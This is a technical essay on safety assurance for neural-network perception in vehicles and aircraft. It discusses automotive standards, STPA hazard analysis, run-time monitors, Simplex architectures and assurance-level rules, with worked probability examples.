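Little public evidence yet shows how well this works for a network that detects pedestrians. In May 2026 the chip-design company Synopsys announced the first ISO/PAS 8800 product certification, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026). The product is a circuit design that protects data on a vehicle's internal network. It supports cars that use AI but is not a trained model, so the certificate doesn't show that an assessor can judge one.

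### Can anyone exhaust the rare situations?

Philip Koopman, the originator of UL 4600, argues that rare situations are so numerous that developers may never find all the unknown hazards. Each situation may be extremely unlikely, but together they can account for much of the risk.

The strength of this argument depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose that a car meets some hazard that nobody foresaw once every 100,000 hours on average, so the total rate is $R = 10^{-5}$ per hour. Suppose also that these hazards come in $N$ equally common kinds. Testers drive for $T$ hours, and after the first encounter with each kind the developers repair the car perfectly. A given kind escapes the whole test with probability $e^{-RT/N}$, so the expected rate that remains is

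$$R_{\text{left}} = R\,e^{-RT/N}.$$

After 10 million hours of testing, $RT$ is 100. If there are only ten kinds of hazard, the remaining rate is $10^{-5} \times e^{-10}$, or about one hazard in 2 billion hours. If there are 100,000 kinds, the testers find about 100 of them and the rate falls by only 0.1%, even though the starting rate and the testing time are the same in both cases.

We can't tell from a list of triggering conditions which case applies. Radlak and colleagues cite researchers who identified 1,470 hazards for computer vision algorithms, and even that list may leave out most of the rare ones.

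Supporters of SOTIF can partly answer this, because ISO 21448 asks developers to evaluate the risk that remains from unknown hazards, not to find every one. The test drives supply some evidence about that risk. In the case with 100,000 kinds, the testers would still be meeting a new kind of hazard every 100,000 hours at the end of the test, so they would know that the car was not ready. Koopman's argument therefore shows that finding and repairing hazards one at a time may hardly reduce the risk, not that the risk is impossible to measure.

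A maker can also reduce risk without foreseeing each hazard, by lowering the speed, adding different kinds of sensors or limiting the roads on which the function operates. BMW's first system of this type, the subject of *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. These limits exclude most of the odd situations a car would meet in a city and make many of the rest less dangerous.

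Rare situations also cause problems for hand-written software, so the argument is more about open roads than neural networks. Whether a component is learned matters mainly when it is repaired. A network may respond sensibly to situations absent from its training data, and retraining on one rare case may help with similar ones, but it may also introduce errors elsewhere. In the example with 100,000 kinds, each repair removes a hazard that occurs once in 10 billion hours, so one new fault that occurs once in a million hours would cancel out 10,000 repairs.

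### From the car's risk to the network's target

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, describes how BMW developed and released its level 3 system (on the industry's scale of 0 to 5). At level 3 the driver may look away from the road but has to take over on request. Werling and his co-authors found a more practical problem with ISO 21448, which suggests dividing the acceptable risk for such a vehicle into performance targets for its components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this division has already been made, and ISO states that hazard and risk analysis are outside the document's scope.

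Werling's team think that the existing standards suffice for driver assistance (up to level 2). Their example is a lane-keeping system. Even an attentive driver could not control a violent steering movement, so engineers limit the steering force with a simple mechanism that they develop to the highest safety level in ISO 26262. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the maker might accept one such failure every 1,000 hours, a rate that a field test can check. At level 3 the driver is not watching, and safety depends mostly on the sensors and the software that interprets them. On this account, SOTIF works well as long as a person can catch the errors.

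Their own method is to build a redundant system, measure the uncertainty in each part and combine the results. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The team estimate each miss rate by adding one to the misses and two to the encounters, so that a sensor without a miss doesn't count as perfect:

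$$p_1=\tfrac{1}{1002},\qquad p_2=\tfrac{2}{1002},\qquad p_3=\tfrac{3}{1002}$$

The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

Testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. The redundant design and the assumption of independence reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

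The independence assumption is also the weak point, as it was for Butler and Finelli's three versions of a program. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000 a parked van hides the pedestrian from all three sensors until it is too late. The chance of failure is then about ten times higher than under independence, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a case. Werling's team present independence only as a first analysis, and their full framework has a step for dependent performance. They also warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, not realism.

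None of these calculations depends on whether a neural network interprets the camera's images, so the team can use largely the same methods for learned and ordinary components. This supports the view that learned components need no paradigm of their own. But the team would change established automotive practice for sensors and conventional algorithms as well as learned components. Their main objection to ISO 26262 is that it expects developers to resolve every error they find, whereas a perception system will always make some errors, however engineers build it. They also object to separating SOTIF from functional safety, because engineers outside the car industry already treat a sensor's insufficiency as a functional safety problem.

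A new international project may supply some of the missing numbers. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state-media report in German, announces a standard for AI safety in vehicles under joint Chinese and American leadership. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving. The standard's developers have to divide this limit among AI subsystems in different scenarios, a division that Werling's team found missing. The figure is hard to judge without knowing which incidents count, since one collision in 10,000 hours would be far worse than one needless stop.

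### Standards in revision

ISO has started to revise all three documents. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a new ISO 8800 series as projects for full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover methods such as machine learning in detail. ISO is also preparing a technical report on using the existing specification, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists its start date as 2 June. ISO (2026) began studying a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 on 3 July.

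The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along, though its parts seem to be moving at different speeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026) shows that comments on a second working draft of the vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026. The project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as change management, lists a 12-week ballot on a more advanced draft starting on 14 October 2026. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, puts that stage for the standard at the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO's record is the better guide for Part 8, but it gives no publication date for the complete edition.

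The new edition of ISO 26262 may still give machine learning more attention. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) lists updates for artificial intelligence among the topics the edition needs to cover. Omnex says the committees have yet to settle how to validate machine learning, including training data, and how to measure whether a set of scenarios is complete. The draft scope of Part 8 continues to exclude the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. If ISO keeps that exclusion, a network that runs exactly as trained but overlooks a pedestrian will still fall under ISO 21448 and the ISO 8800 series.

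## Does hazard analysis of the whole system make the component's internals irrelevant?

One of the two main car safety standards covers harm caused by a malfunction, and the other covers harm that occurs without one. The distinction makes no difference to the person the car hits, and one school of safety engineering doesn't use it.

This school holds that safety is a property of whole systems, not of components. A pedestrian detector can't injure anyone by itself. Whether a wrong output is dangerous depends on the car's speed, its brakes, the traffic behind it and the code that uses the output. Engineers must therefore identify which outputs are dangerous in which situations, and design the system so that those outputs don't lead to harm. They can do this without knowing how the detector works inside, or even whether a programmer wrote it or a training procedure produced it. If safety requires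 nothing more, learned components don't need a paradigm of their own.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The best-known version of this argument comes from Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, who proposed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s. STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, whereas older methods such as fault trees treat it as a chain of failures. People, software and organisations have to keep the system within safe limits, and an accident happens when they don't. Her colleague John Thomas's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial* (2013) lists the causes that the model covers, including broken components, design errors, flawed requirements and unsafe interactions between components.

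An unsafe interaction can occur even when every part works as specified. Suppose a detector detects a woman pushing a bicycle in every frame but labels her "pedestrian" in some frames and "cyclist" in others. The braking code acts only after five frames in a row with the same label, and it restarts the count whenever the label changes. The detector never misses her and the code follows its specification, but the car doesn't brake. This is roughly what happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Studying the network's weights would not reveal this fault. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's lessons to AI, including that reliable components are not enough for safety and that reliable software is not necessarily safe.

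Leveson's work only partly supports people who want to keep existing practice. In her slides for a 2024 talk, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, she calls for a "paradigm change" in safety engineering as a whole, from making components more reliable to enforcing safe behaviour. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, also argue that redundancy is of limited use for software and that probabilistic approaches do not apply to it. Her position supports the claim that learned components need nothing that other software doesn't need, but not the claim that existing practice handles other software well.

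### Automatic braking, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains it to engineers. The self-driving city car from the low-sun example can show how it works, again with invented figures.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. Here these are death or injury to people outside the car, to its passengers, and to people in the cars behind. Next come the hazards:

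- The car is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance.
- The car brakes hard without need while another car follows closely.

Analysts then invert each hazard into a constraint, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes. The first becomes "the car must stay at least its stopping distance away from any person in its path". At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes bite and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that distance is

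$$d = 13.9 \times 0.3 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 16\ \text{metres}.$$

The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what. Thomas (2018) describes its basic loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and keeps a "process model" of the current situation. In the car, ordinary braking code sends commands to the brakes. Its process model, based on the wheel sensors and the detector's reports, represents the path as clear or somebody as 30 metres ahead. A planner above the braking code chooses the car's speed, and the maker, above the planner, decides where the car may drive and receives reports from the fleet.

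Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | The brake command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking, although the car is about to come within 16 metres of a person in its path |
| The controller gives it | Hard braking with nobody in the path and another car close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts when only 10 metres remain, so the car hits the person at about 36 km/h |
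| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The code releases the brakes while the car is still rolling towards the person |

So far the analysts have not mentioned a neural network. If the maker replaced the camera and network with a radar, the analysts would only have to rename the box that provides the feedback.

The network appears when they look for causal scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe command might occur. The braking code might fail to brake for several reasons:

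- The detector did not report the person, so the code believed that the path was clear.
- The detector reported her, but the code kept starting its count again when her label changed.
- The code sent the command, but the road was too slippery for the assumed deceleration.
- The planner had chosen a speed at which nobody could have seen her in time, because she stepped out from behind a van.

Each scenario adds constraints. The code must keep its count when a label changes, and the planner must match the speed to the road surface and to how far the car can see. Programmers can implement these constraints and testers can check them in the established way.

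### The step that needs a number

In the scenario where the detector misses the person, however, the natural constraint is "the detector must report every person in the car's path in time". No neural network working from camera images can meet this, so a usable requirement has to specify how often and in which conditions the detector may fail.

Suppose that the detector can recognise people from 40 metres away and handles ten frames a second. At 50 km/h the car covers the 24 metres between first sight and the last moment to brake in 1.7 seconds, or 17 frames. If a person steps into the path once every 1,000 hours, and the maker accepts one collision in 10 million hours, the detector may fail to report

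$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-4}$$

of these people in time, or one in 10,000. The hazard of needless braking sets a limit in the other direction. If the maker accepts one needless hard stop every 10,000 hours, the braking system may produce only one in 360 million frames. Developers can usually make a detector miss fewer people by lowering the score at which it reports one, but this also produces more false reports. Waiting for several frames in agreement filters out false reports but uses up part of the 1.7 seconds.

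STPA identifies both hazards but provides neither number. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it as not focusing on reliability, failures or the likelihood of risks, and *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case analysis. Leaving out likelihood makes sense for conventional code, where nobody has a credible failure probability and engineers can reasonably demand an absolute rule. For a detector, engineers have to get the numbers from risk-based methods, like those that Pai used for the taxi sign and Werling's team used for the traffic-jam system. The whole-system argument therefore depends on a probability for the component whose internals it ignores, although Leveson and Thomas distrust probabilities for software.

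The system-level view still helps a great deal, because designers can require less of the detector. If they change the planner so that the car drives at 30 km/h, the stopping distance falls to about 7 metres and the car has 4 seconds, or about 40 frames, to recognise the person. This requires no change to the network. But if the network has never learned to recognise people lying in the road, 40 frames will help little more than 17.

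### What published analyses found and missed

Analysis of the whole system can reveal hazards that an audit of the model would miss. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning of blood poisoning in premature babies, a controller that learns how much insulin to give, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The warning system is a simple linear model that advises doctors. The model's accuracy could pass an audit, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alerts, the model becomes a controller in practice.

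Rismani and colleagues found that the search for unsafe commands needed little modification. They had to add one kind of causal scenario, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system does faster than the safeguards change. The developers they worked with said they had little insight into or control over what the models had learned, so drawing a boundary around the model alone was not very useful. The analysts instead drew their boundaries around data collection, development and use.

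One hazard on the researchers' list for the warning system is a model that "does not meet performance requirements". This is a sensible entry, but the analysis doesn't define those requirements, so somebody still has to. The researchers checked their list against the literature and with experts, which can't reveal hazards that everybody overlooked.

Most earlier hazard analyses of systems with learned components did not examine how developers produced the model, although the cause of a network's error often lies in its data or training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA or a related method to such systems, most often self-driving vehicles. Fourteen used the method without modification, and only two analysed the development process as well as the system in operation.

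Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, also covers the stages of development and the layers inside the network. They tried it on an emergency braking system whose controller had learned to brake by trial and error in simulation. With ordinary STPA, they found that the controller might not send the correct signal. DeepSTPA added possible reasons, such as developers leaving a goal out of the training reward or the filters in an image-processing layer being too coarse.

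These additions are less useful than they sound. For one fault, the safety requirements were to use more varied training data, balance trying new actions against repeating good ones, replay past experience during training, and reward intermediate progress. Developers already commonly use all four techniques, and none sets a limit on how often the controller may fail to brake. Qi and colleagues rate their version as comprehensive in the hazards it finds and STPA as only partial, but this is their own judgement. They also rate it as slower and more difficult than STPA.

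Practitioners have had similar trouble with the model itself. In the 2022 study, Shalaleh Rismani's team asked 30 people at six companies for their first impressions of STPA and of failure mode and effects analysis. The participants managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They liked the methods' structure, and several valued STPA for connecting the model to the people around it. But they found it hard to draw a control structure for a model, and they wondered how either method would work for a system with no defined use. *RL-STPA* similarly reports that STPA's steps "map clearly to engineered components" but that analysts have to reinterpret them for controllers trained by trial and error.

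### Supplements at York, a revised process in Washington

John McDermid and nine colleagues at the University of York are among the strongest advocates of building on existing practice. They write in *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes". Engineers should still search for single points of failure, for instance. But they argue that these processes need supplements, because autonomous systems work in complicated surroundings, pursue goals that nobody has fully defined, and often use machine learning for critical functions.

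They divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and analyse two kinds of error separately. The first analysis covers errors in the system's picture of the world. It adapts the hazard and operability study, an established technique in which a team works through possible deviations from the intended design. For the braking car, the team might ask what happens if the detector places a person 5 metres too far away, or loses track of her behind a van. The second analysis looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if the picture were perfect, such as braking so hard on a bend that the car slides.

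Both analyses produce safety requirements. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) then starts from the requirements for the learned component and works through its data, training, independent testing and installation. Because AMLAS examines how developers made the component, York's supplements don't treat it as a black box. Researchers outside York have used AMLAS for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians.

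McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed", and they say the same of the standards. They also think engineers need to reconsider the usual account of failure, in which a fault in a component causes an error in its internal state, and the error causes a failure that others notice. When a network overlooks a person, the fault is hard to identify. No single weight is wrong, and the fault might be a gap in the data, the choice of network or the point at which training stopped.

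*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, keeps the basic steps of safety engineering, from hazard analysis to maintenance, and describes how designers allocate risk targets to components. But the committee says that the routine of requirements, implementation and testing has to change, because the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete.

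The committee proposes breaking the operating conditions down into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing in the rain. Developers then set an accuracy target for each scenario and plan how much data they need to reach it, and how varied that data must be. A separate team collects the test data. Without such targets, training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. The committee calls this "a fundamental change in the way ML systems are developed", whereas the York team speak of supplements, but they ask for much of the same work.

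The committee also wants the system to allow for the detector's uncertainty. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down, come closer and look again. This is a whole-system remedy, but it relies on a different property of the component, accurate estimates of its own uncertainty. When the detector gives a probability of 99%, it has to be right 99% of the time in conditions like those on the road. The car also needs a novelty detector to recognise objects unlike any in the training data. Developers can test it on objects they have held back, but they can't check before release that these resemble the unfamiliar objects the car will meet.

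To show how far networks fall short, the committee compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, with failure rates below $10^{-9}$ for critical subsystems. This exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is per picture, the second is normally per hour, and no car relies on a single picture. Pai's taxi-sign system could tolerate an even higher error rate per frame, but only for a minor hazard and only if misses are independent, so the committee is still right that statistical learning alone will not close the gap. It concludes that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards" and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy in all their operating conditions, and so rejects the idea that good system design makes the component's quality unimportant.

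### A requirement is not evidence

Hazard analysis specifies what a component must achieve but provides no evidence that the component achieves it. If someone replaced the car's detector with a program that never reports anybody, the losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe commands in the analysis would all remain correct, and so would the requirement to miss at most one person in 10,000.

Defenders of conventional treatment can reply that this is also true of ordinary software, since replacing the braking code with a faulty version wouldn't change the analysis. Engineers have always relied on reviews, traceability, structural coverage and tests, rather than hazard analysis, for evidence that software works. That is correct, but it means the whole-system argument covers only hazard analysis, and the disputed methods are among those that provide the other evidence. For a learned detector,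 most of that evidence has to come from tests.

The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be "identifiable". This raises a different problem, because STPA also depends on a good list of causes. Whole-system analysis can respond with a short list of failures at the detector's output, which analysts can write without examining the network's internals. The detector can miss a person, report one who isn't there, report too late, or give a wrong position or speed. Analysts can then design the car to cope with each case.

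Analysts can't easily list the conditions in which a learned component makes each error. They need those conditions to estimate how often the errors happen and to judge whether a second sensor would fail at the same time. For example, a learned detector may tend to miss people who stand in front of a row of parked cars, and the radar may lose the same people among the echoes from the cars. Analysts who don't know about the detector's weakness have no reason to check whether the radar shares it, and may wrongly count on the radar as a backup.

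Complex conventional software can also fail in ways that no analyst listed in advance. A race condition, for example, may appear only when two threads run in an unlucky order. But after the first incident, engineers can usually find the shared variable, understand exactly when the fault occurs and search for the same mistake elsewhere. When a learned detector misses a person under an umbrella in the rain at dusk, they don't know whether the umbrella, the rain or the light was responsible, so they have to vary the image and see what changes the output.

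The National Academies recommend such experiments, along with tools that show which parts of an image a network relies on, because networks can learn accidental patterns. One system meant to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A hazard analysis could have listed "reports a dog when there is a bear" as a dangerous output, but it would not have shown that the system needed testing on bears without snow.

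## Can a conventionally built monitor carry the safety claim?

If engineers can't show that a network meets its safety requirement, they can assign the requirement to a run-time monitor, a separate and much simpler component that they know how to verify. The monitor checks the network in operation and switches to a safe fallback when the system nears a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes relies on such a design. Most established practice could then still apply, because the component responsible for safety would be ordinary code.

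### Simplex and the moment to switch

The classic form of the design is the Simplex architecture, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simple safe controller serves as a backup, and a monitor selects which one is in control. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. For a taxiing aircraft, it could simply apply the brakes.

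Designers have to work out the switching rule afresh for each system, and it has to act early. Take an aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second, points 5 degrees away from the taxiway's direction and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts sideways by

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 2} \times \sin 5^\circ \approx 2.2\ \text{metres}.$$

If the pavement ends 5 metres from the correct path, the monitor's position estimate may be 1 metre out, and the aircraft may drift another 2.2 metres before it stops, the monitor has to brake once the aircraft seems to be 1.8 metres off the path. At half the speed, the drift is only about 0.5 metres, so the monitor can wait until about 3.5 metres. These figures are invented, but real ones can be calculated from mechanics and the accuracy of the position sensor, without knowing how the network works.

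*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the system stays safe at every step, whatever the network outputs. The proof assumes that the system starts in a state where the safe controller has a safe action, that this action always leads to another such state, and that the monitor never approves an unsafe action.

### A badly trained network on a taxiway

Run-time assurance is the broader name for such designs in aviation. The standards body ASTM covers them in F3269, whose 2017 edition describes how to limit the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, takes a complex function to mean a learned component. According to his slides, ASTM hoped the FAA would accept monitors built this way as sufficient, so that makers could keep changing the complex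 function without recertifying the aircraft. This would allow the updates Durand wants for Joby's models.

Cofer, who works for Collins, also wanted the architecture to replace structural coverage as the protection against unintended functions. He accepts that the network "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety.

His team tried the idea on an aircraft that taxied by camera. A network estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre line, and the steering used this estimate. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance:

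- The preferred monitor added up velocity readings from GPS.
- A vision program looked for the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and it corrected the drift in the GPS estimate.
- An inertial monitor added up acceleration readings when neither of the others was available.

A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commanded normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some needless stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, but the team used it only to decide when the aircraft could resume after an intervention.

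To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to Collins Aerospace, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and had support from the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer's slides give no success rate over many runs, so the experiment shows that the design can work but not how often it fails.

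It worked because engineers can measure an aircraft's position without the network. The monitors also didn't need to be as accurate as the network. An estimate that is off by a metre would be poor for steering along a painted line, but it is good enough to keep an aircraft on the pavement. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a similar arrangement for a neural autopilot in formation flight, where conventional functions avoid collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

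### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 lets carmakers divide a safety requirement between two channels, a method called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into one at C and one at A, two at B, or one at D and one at QM. QM (quality management) means normal good development without any of the standard's safety methods. Each channel must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and developers must show that the two are sufficiently independent, which normally rules out using two copies of the same program.

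The even split helps little with a network, because developers would still have to satisfy the methods for ASIL B, and many of those don't work for trained models. The split into D and QM frees the network from the safety methods, but the monitor then has to meet the whole requirement at the original level. This is easy for a requirement like "the car must not exceed 60 km/h". For "the car must not hit a pedestrian", developers would need a conventional channel that detects pedestrians well enough for ASIL D without the network, and they usually chose a network because they had no such channel.

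### One in a million or one in ten thousand

A less demanding argument gives the network some credit. An accident then needs two errors together:

$$P(\text{uncaught error}) = P(\text{model wrong}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

Suppose that a network overlooks one obstacle in 1,000 and a monitor on another sensor also overlooks one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both overlook the same obstacle once in a million encounters. But if the monitor misses one in ten of exactly those obstacles that the network finds hard, the result is

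$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-4},$$

which is a hundred times worse.

Testing each part separately would not reveal the difference. In a million encounters the network is wrong 1,000 times. In the dependent case the monitor misses 100 of those obstacles and 900 of the other 999,000, which is still one in 1,000 overall. Testers need to know the monitor's miss rate on the network's errors. By the formula for failure-free testing, supporting a miss rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 network errors without a miss, and finding that many takes about 3 million encounters. Supporting a rate of one in ten takes only 30 errors, or about 30,000 encounters.

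According to *GURU* (2026), engineers in nuclear plants guard against faults common to identical copies of software by using systems of different design. A conventional monitor for a network already has this diversity, since the two share neither code nor training data. Both may still fail under the same conditions. For example, fog can hide an obstacle from two cameras regardless of which programs interpret the images.

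### A lidar that checks for obstacles

Bansal and colleagues tested a conventional obstacle checker on a learned driving system in a simulator. The checker uses lidar and a geometric method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and its settings. If $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.2 metres, which are invented values, the checker is guaranteed to detect an object one metre high from 40 metres away, but an object 30 centimetres high only from 5 metres. With the brakes assumed earlier for the city car, a car can stop within 40 metres from about 83 km/h and within 5 metres from about 25 km/h. Relying on the guarantee therefore limits the car's speed, and the limit is lower if the maker wants to cover shorter obstacles.

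In the first test the researchers put an obstacle in the car's lane and made the learned system ignore it. The car collided in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it, although every run with the checker ended with the car standing still. In the second test the obstacle stood in the next lane and posed no danger. The learned system alone finished the route every time, but with the checker the car finished only one run in ten, because the checker could not tell which lane the obstacle was in. When the researchers gave the checker the lane positions that the network had detected, the car finished seven in ten.

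Safety engineers normally forbid such use of unverified data in a checker. Bansal and colleagues prove that it preserves the guarantee as long as the borrowed output and the output being checked are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. The two may still fail together in bad light, and by their own formula the risk is then higher than with a checker that borrows nothing. The guarantee excludes these joint failures and assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stay still or move away.

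### What should the camera have seen?

The lidar can detect an object, but it can't identify it as a child about to run or a no-entry sign. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing run-time filters mainly check physical conditions such as collisions and the limits of the drivable area. When safety depends on what an image means, a monitor needs some other way to check the network's answer.

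Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three ways with a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of them, under a strict test in which its box had to match the true runway closely. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approach for which the team had designed the system. The second compared properties such as brightness with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. These results follow from their figures:

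| Monitor | Network errors caught | All images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

A program that rejected 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the three monitors together did only slightly better than chance. The first, the only one that engineers could readily verify by conventional means, was barely better than chance alone. It checked whether conditions were suitable for the network, whereas Cofer's monitors checked the network's answer. The monitors were simple ones chosen to illustrate categories, and better ones may exist. Dario and colleagues still conclude that individual monitors make the system unavailable too much of the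 time for safety-critical use.

On artificially corrupted images, the second monitor caught more errors, but often by rejecting nearly every image. With slight noise, it caught every error but rejected 99.8% of the images. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the errors.

Monitors can also check whether a network's answers make sense over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports on one that raised an alarm when a nearby pedestrian vanished from the network's output without leaving the scene. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, and in 100 difficult ones it caught 29 of 31 failures that would otherwise have gone undetected. In the other two, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. The monitor therefore missed about 6% of the failures, and with so few failures the true share could be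 as high as 19% at 95% confidence. This is close to the pessimistic case in the arithmetic above. Such a rule also works only if the network has detected the pedestrian at least once. *TRIM* (2026) describes a similar limit for monitors that rely on the network's own confidence, since an object that the network overlooks completely may leave no detection whose confidence can be checked.

One response is to train the monitor too. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, to recognise when a detector has missed a person. This may catch more errors, but developers then have to assure a second network, and the safety claim no longer rests on conventional software.

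### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback has to be available and safer than carrying on. A car that stops in a motorway lane, or an aircraft that halts on a runway where another is about to land, may create a new hazard. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to be a function that can keep flying it. For a later collision-avoidance project, Cofer's team planned to use a conventional avoidance function as the backup, whose safety depended on assumptions about how other traffic behaves.

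False alarms add to the risk even when the monitor never misses an error. Suppose that a taxiing aircraft strikes something because of an uncaught error once in a million trips, that its monitor orders a needless halt once in 100 trips, and that one halt in 10,000 leads to a collision. The halts then cause

$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

collisions per trip, as many as the errors that the monitor lets through. Making the monitor more cautious would reduce one figure and raise the other.

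### Should the network get a lower level?

In aviation, the practical question is whether a maker may develop a network to a lower assurance level because a monitor protects the aircraft. The usual rules often permit this for conventional items. If a catastrophe would require two independent items to both fail, the maker can develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

EASA, the European regulator, is stricter about learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it allows no reduction in level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system, and that for now it accepts no learned components with items at level A or B. The first rule may mean only that a network shares the level of its function. On a stricter reading, a network in a catastrophic function would need level A even behind a level A monitor, so EASA would not accept it. The FAA gave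 Collins no reduction for its cruise-altitude network either, although this mattered little because the function was only at level D.

The objection is that EASA denies learned components a reduction in assurance level that conventional components can get with the same architecture. If the monitor prevents the harm, a higher level for the network adds work but little safety, particularly since some of that work, such as structural coverage, provides little evidence about a network. The rule also gives makers less reason to build a run-time assurance architecture, since they have to assure the network in full anyway.

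A good argument supports EASA's caution, though. As with the hydrogen shutdown, accidents become more frequent when the protection has to act more often, so a network that often strays towards a limit makes the aircraft less safe even with the same monitor. A defender of lower levels could reply that this is a reason to measure how often the network strays rather than to demand more rigorous development.

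A rule that depended on what the monitor can measure would fit the evidence better than one rule for all learned components. There is a strong case for a lower assurance level for steering along a taxiway, because position sensors can check the result and braking is usually safe. The results of Dario and colleagues support refusing a lower level for an obstacle detector whose monitor has to determine what the camera should have seen. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's limits are provisional and will change as assurance techniques improve.

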